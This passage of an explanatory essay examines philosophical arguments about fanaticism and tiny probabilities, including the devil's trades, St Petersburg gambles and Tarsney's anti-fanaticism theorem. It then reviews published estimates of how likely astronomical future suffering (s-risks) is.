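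Voting is an intermediate choice. Your candidate has some chance of winning whether or not you vote, and your vote raises it slightly. If you stay at home instead, you can enjoy an hour of television whoever wins. According to Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, early work on the subject put the chance of casting the decisive vote between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. With 20 million voters, that is between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 2 million.

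Tarsney sees efforts to prevent human extinction in the same way. Humanity might survive without your donation or go extinct despite it. If you give the money to very poor people instead, they will be slightly less poor however the future turns out.

Tarsney suggests that we describe these cases as "very small probabilities" because we think about the difference we make, when we should care about how things turn out. In the second table, the long shot does better than the safe option slightly more than half the time, because the two options win the prize in different states. But we can rearrange the states so that both options win the prize together 499,999 times in a million, both miss it another 499,999 times, and only the long shot wins it in the remaining 2. This doesn't change either option's chance of each outcome. Anyone who prefers the long shot in one arrangement but not the other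 must therefore care about making a difference as well as about the results.

Tarsney therefore defines a general anti-fanaticism, which covers any starting probability. In its negative form, there is some guaranteed worsening of the world, and some probability p, such that a rational agent would always prefer increasing the chance of a terrible outcome by up to p to accepting the worsening. This must hold however terrible the outcome is and however likely it already was. This claim is much stronger than the narrow one, and Tarsney argues that it leads to circular preferences.

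### Two chances of hell

Suppose a hell would contain 10^20 years of suffering. In one case, its probability is 10^-12, and you can reduce that to zero by making some sacrifice. In the other, its probability is 1 in 1,000, and the same sacrifice lowers it by 10^-12, to 0.000999999999. In both cases, the sacrifice reduces expected suffering by 100 million years.

There is a good argument for treating the two versions alike. Your sacrifice has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the hell in both, so if it is almost certainly pointless in one, it is in the other too. A billion such sacrifices would also reduce the chance of the likelier hell from 1 in 1,000 to zero. The last of them would remove a remaining chance of 10^-12, which is the choice you face with the remote hell. If you would make all the others but not that one, you need to explain why it is worth less when it reduces the chance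 of hell by the same amount.

On the other hand, our intuition against fanaticism may be about which dangers deserve our attention, rather than how likely a sacrifice is to matter. If a billion people acting together could remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of hell, their effort would look like an ordinary collective precaution. If the chance of hell were only one in a trillion, they could remove no more than that, and it might seem absurd to organise anyone's life around something that is almost sure never to happen.

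A society has good reason to spend far more on the more likely hell, because there is a billion times as much risk to remove. That is a weaker reason for one person to pay more for the same reduction in probability, especially if nobody else is contributing. So someone who works on a risk of 1 in 1,000 can fairly say that the scenario isn't remote, but may still have to defend giving up a lot to change its probability slightly.

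### Four choices

No single choice is fanatical under the definition, but we can ask whether someone who rejects fanaticism could make it.

A seat belt is the easiest case. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in which driving 500 miles or cycling 35 carries a chance of death of about one in a million. For a driver with 40 years left to live, that is an average loss of 21 minutes of life. A belt that halved the risk would save about ten minutes and take a few seconds to fasten. The reason to wear it doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, since only one ordinary life is at stake.

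A nuclear safety rule involves similar probabilities. Suppose it cuts the chance of a meltdown from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor per year. Across 400 reactors over 40 years, the expected number of meltdowns falls from 0.16 to 0.08. An inspector at one plant will almost certainly never prevent a meltdown, but the rule has about an 8 percent chance of preventing one somewhere.

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for projects to protect the long-term future without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer reactors. This argument is limited, because someone who ignores every chance below one in a trillion can still wear a seat belt and regulate reactors. Kokotajlo also thinks it is naive to insist on prioritizing extinction prevention even if the chance of success is one in a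 quadrillion.

A suffering risk with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is more likely than a fatal crash on a 500-mile drive. Lewis thinks the charge of Pascal's mugging starts to look reasonable only at probabilities of around 10^-10. A project that could remove a tenth of the 1-in-1,000 risk would lower its probability by 1 in 10,000, and supporting that project requires no fanatical premise. If one person's career would lower the probability by only 10^-12, that person faces the same question as in the case of the likelier hell.

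The mugger's case is different because he can keep raising his offer. Someone who would pay him at any probability, however small, as long as the promised reward was large enough, is a fanatic. Paying at a probability of 10^-16 doesn't by itself make Pascal a fanatic, since an agent who ignores only probabilities below 10^-20 might also pay.

### Three complaints

People who call an argument "Pascalian" may be objecting that the probability is tiny, that no evidence supports it, or that someone chose the stakes to win the argument. Only the first objection is about fanaticism.

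A tiny probability can be well supported. A commenter on Lewis's post imagines larger and larger elections, in which the chance of deciding the result shrinks as fast as the number of people affected grows. Voting seems no less worthwhile in the larger elections, because we understand how votes decide them. Anyone who still objects is objecting to small probabilities as such, and needs a different decision rule rather than better evidence.

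A probability can also be fairly large but rest on almost no evidence. Another commenter describes estimating the chance that a year of AI safety research would prevent a catastrophe by multiplying five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five are wrong in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 100,000. If the errors are independent, it will typically be off by a factor of more than 100. Lewis would lower this kind of estimate before using it.

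Sometimes we lack evidence about whether an action would help or do harm. One commenter proposes to dismiss an argument as a mugging if its logic supports the opposite action equally well. Tarsney raises a related difficulty about extinction. If history is very sensitive to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. But this uncertainty is a reason to find out more before acting, whether the danger is likely or remote.

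The complaint about chosen stakes is that people can raise them to offset doubt. The mugger increases his offer when Pascal doubts him, whereas an asteroid's size doesn't depend on whether we believe it will hit us. Advocates can do something similar without lying, by describing a larger universe or a longer future whenever a listener finds the last scenario unlikely.

A commenter on Lewis's post saw a version of this in school debates. One side says a disaster has a 1 per cent chance. The other side's arguments bring that down to 0.1 per cent and then to 0.01 per cent, but time runs out before it can make five more equally good arguments. The first side replies that even 0.01 per cent is enough, given the stakes. But if each remaining argument had also cut the figure by a factor of ten, it would have fallen to one in a billion.

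## Why every way of weighing small risks has a price

Few people want to be fanatics, but Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either turn down trades that look obviously good or accept that a long series of improvements can leave things no better than before.

### Fifty thousand trades

Their paper opens with a devil who offers a dying person longer and longer lives at slightly lower odds. They also sketch a reversed version about suffering. Suppose you face a chance of 0.999^50,000, or about 1 in 5 × 10^21, of suffering for 10^50,000 years. The devil offers to cut the suffering to a tenth of its length if you accept a probability about 0.1 per cent higher than the current one. You agree, and he repeats the offer until you have made 50,000 trades.

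| Trades made | Years of suffering | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |
| 25,000 | 10^25,000 | 1 in 73 billion |
| 40,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 49,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 49,999 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 100% |

Each trade looks good and cuts the expected suffering to about a tenth. But together, the trades take you from almost certainly not suffering at all to certainly suffering for a year.

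The argument has two premises:

1. Each trade leaves you with a better prospect than the one before.
2. Betterness is transitive: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

It follows that a certain year of suffering is better than a 1 in 5 × 10^21 chance of 10^50,000 years of suffering. The exact numbers don't matter, because a finite number of slight steps connects certainty with any probability above zero. Someone who accepts both premises for every such series of steps is therefore a negative fanatic.

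A fanatic accepts the conclusion and makes all 50,000 trades. A timid person rejects the first premise and refuses at least one of them. In the negative version, timidity means that for some harm and some pair of almost equal probabilities, facing that harm at the higher probability is no better than facing any other harm, however terrible, at the lower one. The third possibility is to reject transitivity and hold that every trade is an improvement but the last prospect is no better than the first.

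Different timid people refuse different trades. Someone who ignores every chance below 10^-15 refuses the 15,479th trade because it raises the probability above that threshold. They would refuse it even if the devil offered to cut the suffering to a single year. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how bad suffering can be refuses early on, when a tenfold cut still leaves the suffering close to the limit.

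Risk aversion doesn't necessarily prevent fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas consider Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets people give a small probability more or less weight than its size suggests. If the weight is above zero and there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be, some outcome is bad enough to make up for the small weight. For example, multiplying 10^50,000 years by a weight of 10^-44 still leaves 10^49,956 years.

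Beckstead and Thomas do not examine intransitivity in detail and are not inclined to accept it, although they think their paradox could reasonably make someone more confident in it. Someone who rejects transitivity can still rank futures by how much suffering they contain, but will have difficulty ranking policies that make those futures more or less likely, because a series of improvements to a policy could end with one no better than the original.

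### The cost of refusing a trade

Francis argues in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paradox, that timidity is much harder to accept in choices about other people, even if it may be tolerable in choices about one's own life. If each of the devil's tickets saved ten times as many lives as the last, at a slightly lower probability, it would seem clearly better to keep taking tickets.

Beckstead and Thomas also have an argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about the trades. Its negative form starts with a 9.9 per cent chance of 10^1,003 years of suffering. Each step cuts that suffering to a tenth but adds one year of suffering in another case, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring.

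| | 9.9% chance | 0.1% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^1,003 years | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 step | 10^1,002 years | 1 year | 0 |
| After 2 steps | 10^1,001 years | 2 years | 0 |
| After 1,000 steps | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 0 |

The last row is a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 years. For some numbers like these, a timid theory implies that the last row is no better than the first. If betterness is transitive, the theory also implies that at least one step is not an improvement, even though that step cuts an enormous amount of suffering to a tenth and adds only one year in a case 99 times less likely.

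Timidity can also make a choice depend on suffering that nobody involved can affect. Suppose that n is a large number of years of suffering and N is a trillion times as large, and that probability p is a trillion times as large as q. Two policies have these results:

| | Chance p | Chance q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, here | 0 | n | 0 |
| Policy 2, here | N | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy, under either policy | n | 0 | 0 |
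| Policy 1, total | n | n | 0 |
| Policy 2, total | N + n | 0 | 0 |

Policy 1 is obviously better if we consider only what happens here, because it brings far less suffering at a far lower probability. But in total, the choice is the devil's trade again. Policy 1 gives a probability of p + q of n years, and Policy 2 gives the slightly lower probability p of more than a trillion times as many. In some case of this kind, a timid person must deny that Policy 1 is better, even though they could choose it if the distant galaxy were empty.

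This result is awkward for someone who wants to reduce suffering. Nobody knows how much suffering the rest of the universe contains, and it would be strange if a decision about factory farms depended on knowing.

### A gamble worse than all its outcomes

Fanaticism conflicts with principles that are at least as hard to give up. In the original St Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle, the payout doubles with every coin toss until the game ends. Its expected payout is infinite even though every possible payout is finite. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism leads to similar gambles, whether or not the fanatic maximises expected value.

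To build one from suffering, start with one year for certain. By negative fanaticism, there is some longer period such that a 1/2 chance of it is worse than the certain year. There is a still longer period such that a 1/4 chance of it is worse than the previous period for certain, and so on. For someone who maximises expected value, the periods could be 3, 13 and 105 years:

- 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1
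- 1/4 × 13 = 3.25, which is more than 3
- 1/8 × 105 = 13.125, which is more than 13

A single gamble can combine them, with a 1/2 chance of 3 years, a 1/4 chance of 13, a 1/8 chance of 105, and so on without end. This gamble is at least as bad as a 1/8 chance of 105 years and otherwise nothing, which is worse than 13 years for certain. The same reasoning applies to every outcome, so the gamble is worse than each of its possible outcomes.

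The gamble is worse than every one of its possible outcomes, which violates a principle that Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance. In its negative form, the principle is that a prospect worse than every possible outcome of another is worse than that other prospect. This would make the gamble worse than itself, which is impossible. A fanatic could keep the principle by giving up outcome-outcome dominance, the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. But Beckstead and Thomas find outcome-outcome dominance even more compelling.

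An agent who minimises expected suffering would choose a trillion years of certain suffering over this gamble, even though the gamble has an even chance of bringing only three years. The agent would make the same choice if someone had already run the gamble and sealed the result in an envelope, despite knowing that the number inside is finite and that some larger certain harm would therefore turn out to be the worse choice.

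The gamble requires outcomes that get worse without limit, so nobody will face it if physics caps how much suffering the universe can hold. But the existence of a cap is an empirical claim, and anyone who relies on it needs to be certain of it, because even a small chance of facing the gamble has the same effect on an expected value. Fanaticism raises a similar problem with infinite suffering, because any chance of it outweighs every finite harm.

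### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it, and that our intuitions about tiny probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the intuition against fanaticism. They also weaken the intuition that a 0.1 per cent rise in probability hardly matters, and that intuition is what makes the devil's trades so attractive.

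In one of Wilkinson's arguments, we suppose that a 10^-22 probability of suffering is never worse than one certain year of it, however much suffering is at stake. If shrinking every amount in proportion doesn't change the comparison, then the gamble is never worse than one certain second either. Somewhere between certainty and 10^-22, there must then be two almost identical probabilities such that any amount of suffering at the lower one is no worse than a single second at the higher one. The only way to avoid this is to let the ranking change with the scale, even though the choices have the same structure.

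Wilkinson's other main argument starts from the thought that it would be odd if our choice between two policies today depended on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since neither policy can affect them. Russell states this as the principle that adding the same known outcome far away should not change which of two local options is better.

Wilkinson then turns to the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know much less. Suppose you reject fanaticism and choose a safe option over a long shot. The right kind of uncertainty about the past can reverse that choice. Once you add the unknown value of life in the Indus Valley to both options, the long shot becomes at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some. It is hard to deny that this makes the long shot better, a principle known as stochastic dominance. But you also know that if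 years of research revealed exactly what happened there, you would go back to the safe option whatever the answer was, which Wilkinson finds more absurd than fanaticism.

The argument doesn't carry over directly to someone who counts only suffering. Russell explains that it requires a background that might be very good or very bad, but if only suffering counts, the background can't be better than zero suffering. Accepting a certain year of harm then raises the minimum total by a year, whereas accepting a remote chance of hell leaves a good chance that the total stays below that new minimum. So the certain harm can't stochastically dominate the risk, no matter how bad the hell is.

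In their reply to Wilkinson, *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024; *Ethics*, January 2025), Bottomley and Williamson note that an opponent of fanaticism can deny that every small increase in risk is worth taking for a large enough reward. That position is consistent, but it is what Beckstead and Thomas mean by timidity, so it still has timidity's drawbacks.

### Russell's doubts about both arguments

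Russell is undecided about fanaticism itself but finds neither the distant-galaxy argument nor Wilkinson's persuasive, because the general principles behind them lead to contradictions.

The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that a better option here stays better whatever prospect we add far away. Suppose that only the amount of suffering matters, and consider a lottery W that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, W causes 2^n years of suffering. Lotteries X and Y use one extra coin as well:

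| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X if the extra coin lands heads, Y if tails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X if the extra coin lands tails, Y if heads | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| X and Y together, either way | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has a 1/2 chance of 1 year of suffering, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7. W has the same probabilities but one more year in each case, so X is better than W, and so is Y. By separability, X here and Y in a distant galaxy must then be better than W in both places. But the table shows that X and Y together cause exactly twice as much suffering as W however the coins land, so the first option would have to be better than the second even though both always contain the same total suffering.

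So even someone who cares only about the amount of suffering must give up either full separability or stochastic dominance. A restricted principle, covering only prospects with finitely many outcomes, avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. But Russell suspects that any reason to believe the restricted principle is equally a reason to believe the general one. Timidity's strange dependence on distant galaxies therefore counts less against it than it first seemed to, since some dependence of this kind is hard for anyone to avoid.

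Wilkinson's argument has a similar weakness. It relies on what Russell calls a reflection principle. Under this principle, if you would judge one option no better than another whatever you learned, you should already judge it no better. But fanatics violate this principle themselves. Take two independent St Petersburg gambles, the second slightly less bad than the first, and suppose we learn how the first turned out. Whatever the result, it is a finite harm, and the second gamble is worse. So the second gamble is never better once we know the result, even though it was better before.

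Russell also tries to repair the case for fanaticism with weaker principles, which leads to an asymmetry between happiness and misery. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is −2^-n. This rises from −1 towards 0, so it has an upper limit, and adding the same number of lives to every outcome never changes the ranking of two gambles. But if negative values of n represent unhappy lives, utility falls without limit. It is −2 for one such life, −1,024 for ten and about −10^30 for a hundred. The theory is therefore fanatical about unhappy lives but not about happy ones. In this model, a 1 in 10^22 chance of 74 unhappy lives is worse than one unhappy life for certain.

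This apparent support for putting worst cases first depends on counting happiness and misery on a single scale. Someone who counts only suffering can reverse the formula and use 2^-s for s years of suffering. The values then have both an upper and a lower limit, and known suffering elsewhere still doesn't affect how options compare. But this formula favors extreme risk-taking, because it ranks a coin toss between no suffering and 10^50,000 years of suffering slightly above one certain year.

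### Three steps to a contradiction

Perhaps we could avoid these problems by rejecting fanaticism more thoroughly, as Tarsney's general anti-fanaticism does. It always prefers a small enough rise in the chance of a terrible outcome, from any starting point, to some certain worsening. Tarsney proves that this is incompatible with three weak principles:

- **No worst outcome:** every outcome could be worse.
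- **Minimal dominance:** a rational agent prefers a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain.
- **Acyclicity:** preferences never run in a circle, with P₁ preferred to P₀, P₂ to P₁, and so on, but P₀ preferred to the last option.

A small example shows why. Suppose the worsening is one more year of suffering, and a rise of one third in probability counts as small. There are three equally likely states, and the numbers are years of suffering.

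| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| P₁ | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| P₂ | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| P₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step removes one year from every state and then adds four years to a single state. The agent avoids a certain worsening, but the probability of the worse outcome rises by a third. General anti-fanaticism therefore requires the agent to prefer P₁ to P₀, P₂ to P₁ and P₃ to P₂. But P₀ is three years for certain and P₃ is four, so by minimal dominance the agent must also prefer P₀ to P₃, which makes the preferences cyclic.

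A third is far too large a probability to treat as small, but the proof works for any threshold. If the threshold is one in a quadrillion, the proof has a quadrillion states and as many steps, and the agent goes from 10^15 years of certain suffering to 10^15 + 1. Tarsney grants that a circle this long is less embarrassing than one with three steps, and harder to exploit, but still considers it a serious problem.

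People who rank futures by their suffering can't easily escape this result. The negative half of the theorem assumes only that suffering could always be worse, which they are likely to accept. They must therefore allow that an agent may sometimes accept a guaranteed worsening to make a terrible outcome very slightly less likely.

Bounded disvalue and tail discounting both avoid circular preferences, so neither can be anti-fanatical in every case. Tail discounting, for instance, does not rule out a large sacrifice that lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 50 per cent to very slightly less. A rule against remote possibilities is therefore not enough to justify calling a small reduction in a fairly likely s-risk "Pascalian".

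### Leaving some options unranked

If an agent must rank every pair of options transitively, the theorem shows that at least one of the three steps above is mistaken, but it doesn't establish fanaticism. Tarsney shows that this result does lead to a weak form of fanaticism, which requires only that a small shift in probability sometimes outweigh a certain change. This weak form is compatible with limits on how bad an outcome can be.

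Tarsney prefers to drop the assumption that the agent must rank every pair of options. Suppose the agent starts with only one preference, for three certain years over four. The agent may move from P₀ to P₁ and then to P₂, each time committing to regard the new option as at least as good as the old one. These commitments make P₂ at least as good as P₀, which is better than P₃, so the agent must stop at P₂. With a quadrillion states, someone could behave like an anti-fanatic for almost a quadrillion steps without ending up with a certain loss.

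On this view, one person can spend a career relieving present suffering and another can spend it slightly lowering the chance of a future hell, without either being irrational. But the view doesn't help someone who hasn't yet decided between them. It also makes the verdict on a particular trade depend on earlier trades, because nothing about the third step itself makes it worse than the first two.

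Unranked options also cause trouble for the reflection principle. Russell shows this with an example about leisure, which can be adapted to suffering. Suppose you can't rank a year of severe depression against a year of severe pain, even if one of them is an hour shorter. One gamble gives you depression if a coin lands heads and pain if it lands tails. Making the depression an hour shorter would improve this gamble. Swapping heads and tails in the original gamble changes no probabilities, so the improved gamble must also be better than the swapped one. Yet if the coin lands heads, you are comparing slightly shorter depression with pain, and if it lands tails, pain with depression. You can't say that the improved gamble is better in either case. Russell notes that a very similar argument applies when we can't rank the gambles, rather than the outcomes.

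### When you are unsure which theory is right

Because every theory has many drawbacks, a sensible person might spread their confidence over several. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can still make the person a fanatic.

Their argument makes three assumptions. Each theory you find possible ranks simple prospects by the expected value of some measure of goodness, called its utility function. Your own preferences do the same with a utility function of their own. And if every theory considers A at least as good as B, you do too, with a strict preference if at least one theory considers A better. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, your utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

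u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

All the weights are above zero, so if suffering can get worse without limit under one theory, and more suffering is worse under the others, your utility has no lower limit either.

Suppose you give 99 per cent of your confidence to a theory on which no amount of suffering is worse than 1,000 years of it, and 1 per cent to a theory on which badness has no limit. For simplicity, assume that each theory's weight equals your confidence in it and that badness is measured in years on both. On the second theory, a 1 in 10^22 chance of 10^30 years of suffering is as bad as 10^8 certain years. Even at a weight of 1 per cent, that counts for a million years, which is worse than 1,000 certain years. Lowering your confidence in the second theory only raises the amount of suffering needed for the same result. If you gave it one part in a trillion, 10^40 years at the same odds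 would be enough.

In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) endorses the claim in the title and compares fanaticism with views that ignore risks below, say, one in a trillion. The theorem doesn't settle whether fanaticism dominates those views, because it assumes that every theory maximises expected utility, and a theory that ignores small probabilities does not.

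Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the result may be a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about the weather. One alternative, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory you find most credible. Someone who is 51 per cent confident in bounded disvalue can then reject fanaticism, but would have to accept it if that confidence fell to 49 per cent and an unbounded theory became the most credible.

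Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that s-risks should come first. Someone who gives some credence to unlimited disvalue will probably also give some to unlimited positive value. They then have to weigh a tiny chance of an immense hell against a tiny chance of an immense paradise, and which matters more depends on the probabilities and sizes of the two outcomes and the weights of the two theories.

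## How likely astronomical suffering is thought to be

None of the main introductions to s-risks gives a numerical probability for them. The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks nobody can calculate a precise probability, and DiGiovanni compares the worst s-risks with extinction but gives no figure. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) calls the probability "non-negligible".

80,000 Hours doesn't know how likely s-risks are, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. One reason for optimism is that people may have strong incentives to prevent such outcomes. Another is that agents in general seek happiness and avoid suffering. But these incentives protect only those with the power to act on them, which caged hens, for example, don't have. Baumann adds that people tend to adopt the cheapest solution to a problem whether or not it causes suffering, and that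 the reasons for optimism don't apply to malice or escalating conflicts.

Forecasts of human extinction give a rough sense of how likely astronomical suffering might be. In March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent on average, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). If s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, as Daniel judged in 2017, their probability might be around 1 per cent. If they are much less likely than extinction, as 80,000 Hours guesses, it could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. However, the forecast stops at 2100, and astronomical suffering might come much later. None of these specialists has proposed a figure such as 1 in 1,000, though it is compatible with what they say.

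### Figures that come close

The essayist Brian Tomasik has published some of the few numbers that bear on the question. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) gives a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents. Tomasik kept this figure in the last revision, in 2019. The main reason given is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured more could run vastly more minds, and unless very few of them suffered, total suffering would rise.

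Much of Tomasik's remaining doubt is about aliens. Suppose compassionate humans would cause half as much suffering as aliens colonising the same region, but there is a 50 per cent chance that Earth's colonisers will be no more compassionate than the aliens. If aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering, colonisation from Earth would cause 0.75 units on average. It would therefore reduce suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise have come were above 75 per cent, and Tomasik finds a chance that high hard to believe.

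On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives 72 per cent for the same question and a 50 per cent chance that intelligence from Earth will colonise the whole galaxy. Neither figure has a time limit. If the first figure also holds for galaxy-wide colonisation, multiplying the two gives 36 per cent. Tomasik describes most of these numbers as quick intuitive guesses.

In *My beliefs*, Pablo Stafforini gave a 1 per cent probability to the claim that colonisation "will cause net suffering", which he later raised to 10 per cent in *My beliefs, updated*. Tomasik's figure at the time of the original estimate was 71 per cent, but the two were answering different questions. Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, took "net suffering" to mean more suffering than happiness, whereas Tomasik meant more suffering than colonisation prevents. On Tomasik's reading, Stafforini's original answer was 99 per cent,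 so he was more confident than Tomasik that colonisation would increase suffering.

The best recent survey evidence concerns digital minds, or computer systems that have experiences. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists in early 2025. The median estimate was a 73 per cent chance that someone will eventually create a digital mind, and a 65 per cent chance that it will happen by 2100. The survey also asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to predict the collective welfare of digital minds ten years after its creation. Of the 52 who answered, 20 per cent expected collective welfare to be negative overall.

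The 20 per cent is a share of respondents, not a probability, so multiplying it by 73 per cent does not give the chance of an s-risk. If every respondent had assigned a 30 per cent chance to misery and a 70 per cent chance to equally intense happiness, none would have expected a negative total. A negative total could also be far too small to count as an s-risk, and a positive one could include enormous suffering. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

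A larger study came close to asking about suffering in AI systems but produced no usable figure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years, and let them revise their answers after seeing anonymous comments from colleagues. One risk concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the harm scale had no category for them, so the researchers told participants to adapt the category for human and civil rights. Several participants said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, and the researchers left the results for this risk out of their main comparison.

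*My Answers to the Big Questions* (Anthis, 2021; last updated March 2026) gives probabilities of 67 per cent for the emergence of artificial consciousness and 75 per cent for human survival to 2100, but none for astronomical suffering.

### Precedents, technology and population

The Center for Reducing Suffering's reasons for not neglecting s-risks (precedents, technology, population and the number of separate routes) support different conclusions.

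Factory farming is the clearest precedent, but all the precedents come from one planet. History also offers grounds for hope. DiGiovanni points to improvements in health and life satisfaction, and to a growing tendency to extend moral concern to other sentient beings.

New technology increases our power both to cause suffering and to prevent it. Industrial methods made factory farming possible, and cultivated meat might end it. Technological progress therefore makes extreme futures more likely, but we can't infer from it whether they will be good or bad.

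Population growth is the strongest argument that an s-risk is likely under the broad definition. If the population grew to a million times today's 8 billion and only 1 life in 10,000 were miserable, there would be 800 billion miserable lives, a hundred times the number of people alive now. But this is weak evidence that outcomes worse than extinction are likely, unless happiness can't make up for suffering.

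### Twenty routes to disaster

Twenty independent routes with a chance of 1 in 20,000 each would give a combined chance of about 1 in 1,000, but the routes people usually describe are not independent. Tomasik's include spreading wild animals to other planets, running simulations of sentient creatures, and using "suffering subroutines", parts of larger programs that may themselves feel pain. Almost all of them require space settlement or digital sentience. The Center replies that the risks from animal farming and authoritarian rule would remain even if digital minds turned out to be impossible. That is true, but farming would probably have to spread well beyond Earth to cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

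To see how much this matters, suppose each route still has an overall chance of 1 in 20,000, but none of them can happen unless some shared condition holds. If the routes are otherwise independent, the results are:

| Chance of the shared condition | Chance of each route if it holds | Overall chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,050 |
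| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,560 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even if most routes to astronomical suffering depend on space settlement, this shared condition makes little difference unless it is very improbable. Anyone who agrees with Tomasik that there is an even chance of colonising the galaxy can therefore still add up the routes' probabilities.

Forgetting the condition altogether is a more serious error. Someone might imagine a future full of digital minds, estimate a 1 in 20,000 chance for each route in that future, and add them up to get 1 in 1,000. If the chance of such a future is only 1 in 100, the correct total is 1 in 100,000.

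Errors of judgement can also affect all the routes at once. If the same person estimates all twenty and is a hundred times too pessimistic about each, the total will be about a hundred times too high. Adding more routes won't correct this error.

Saeri and colleagues warn against a similar mistake with their results. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent or more. The researchers say that nobody should conclude from these figures that the experts expect a catastrophe, because they didn't ask the experts for a combined probability and the risks are likely to be correlated.

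Baumann's FAQ adds that scenarios nobody has foreseen may account for a significant fraction of s-risks. This is a good reason not to treat a list of known routes as complete. But we can't estimate the probability of a route we haven't thought of, and there may also be unforeseen ways to prevent suffering.

### When a story is too convincing

Considering only one way that s-risks could come about can make them seem less likely than they are. Imagining that one way in detail can make them seem more likely than they are, because details make a story more vivid and easier to believe. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a story more probable because of its added details, since each detail can only lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged.

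Suppose someone creates digital minds, which has a 73 per cent chance according to the median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey. The rest of the story has four steps:

1. Digital minds come to do most of the world's work.
2. The work makes them suffer.
3. Their owners don't care.
4. No law protects them.

If each of these steps has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.73 × 0.5^4, or 4.6 per cent. Someone who finds every step believable could easily guess a much higher figure.

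Multiplication can also make the answer too low. People who don't care about digital minds are unlikely to pass laws to protect them, so the last step might have a 90 per cent chance once the third has happened. That would raise the total to 8.2 per cent. Digital minds may also suffer in ways that don't involve work.

Similar caution applies to stories about threats, in which a powerful agent creates suffering to force another agent to give in. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann considers it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale. Researchers have described how this might happen, but people can also construct stories about a third world war, and Baumann is unsure whether those about future suffering are any more plausible.

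### One-in-a-million risks

A probability far below 1 in 1,000 is not enough reason to ignore an s-risk. Lewis's examples of ordinary prudence include buildings as well as jet engines and asteroids. Perhaps one building in a million collapses each year, yet we still admire thorough engineers and blame careless inspectors.

Hardly anyone would call it fanatical to look both ways before crossing a road, even though Lewis estimates that crossing a British road without looking has only about an 8 in a million chance of causing a serious injury. The estimate assumes that 70 million people each cross one road a day, that about 2,000 of them are injured each year, and that failing to look makes an injury 100 times as likely.

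Lewis accepts that some of these precautions may be excessive. Perhaps slightly cheaper flights would be worth an extra crash or two a year. But that would only show that the precautions cost more than they are worth, not that one-in-a-million risks should be ignored altogether. It leaves open whether some much lower threshold makes sense.

This is a good reply to people who think a 1 in 1,000 chance is too small to bother with, but not to people who doubt the chance is that high. Airlines can check their figures against millions of flights a year, but nobody can check estimates of s-risks this way. Asteroids are a closer comparison, since no human has seen one wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can still estimate the danger from past impacts and the objects they track.

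### What supports a probability

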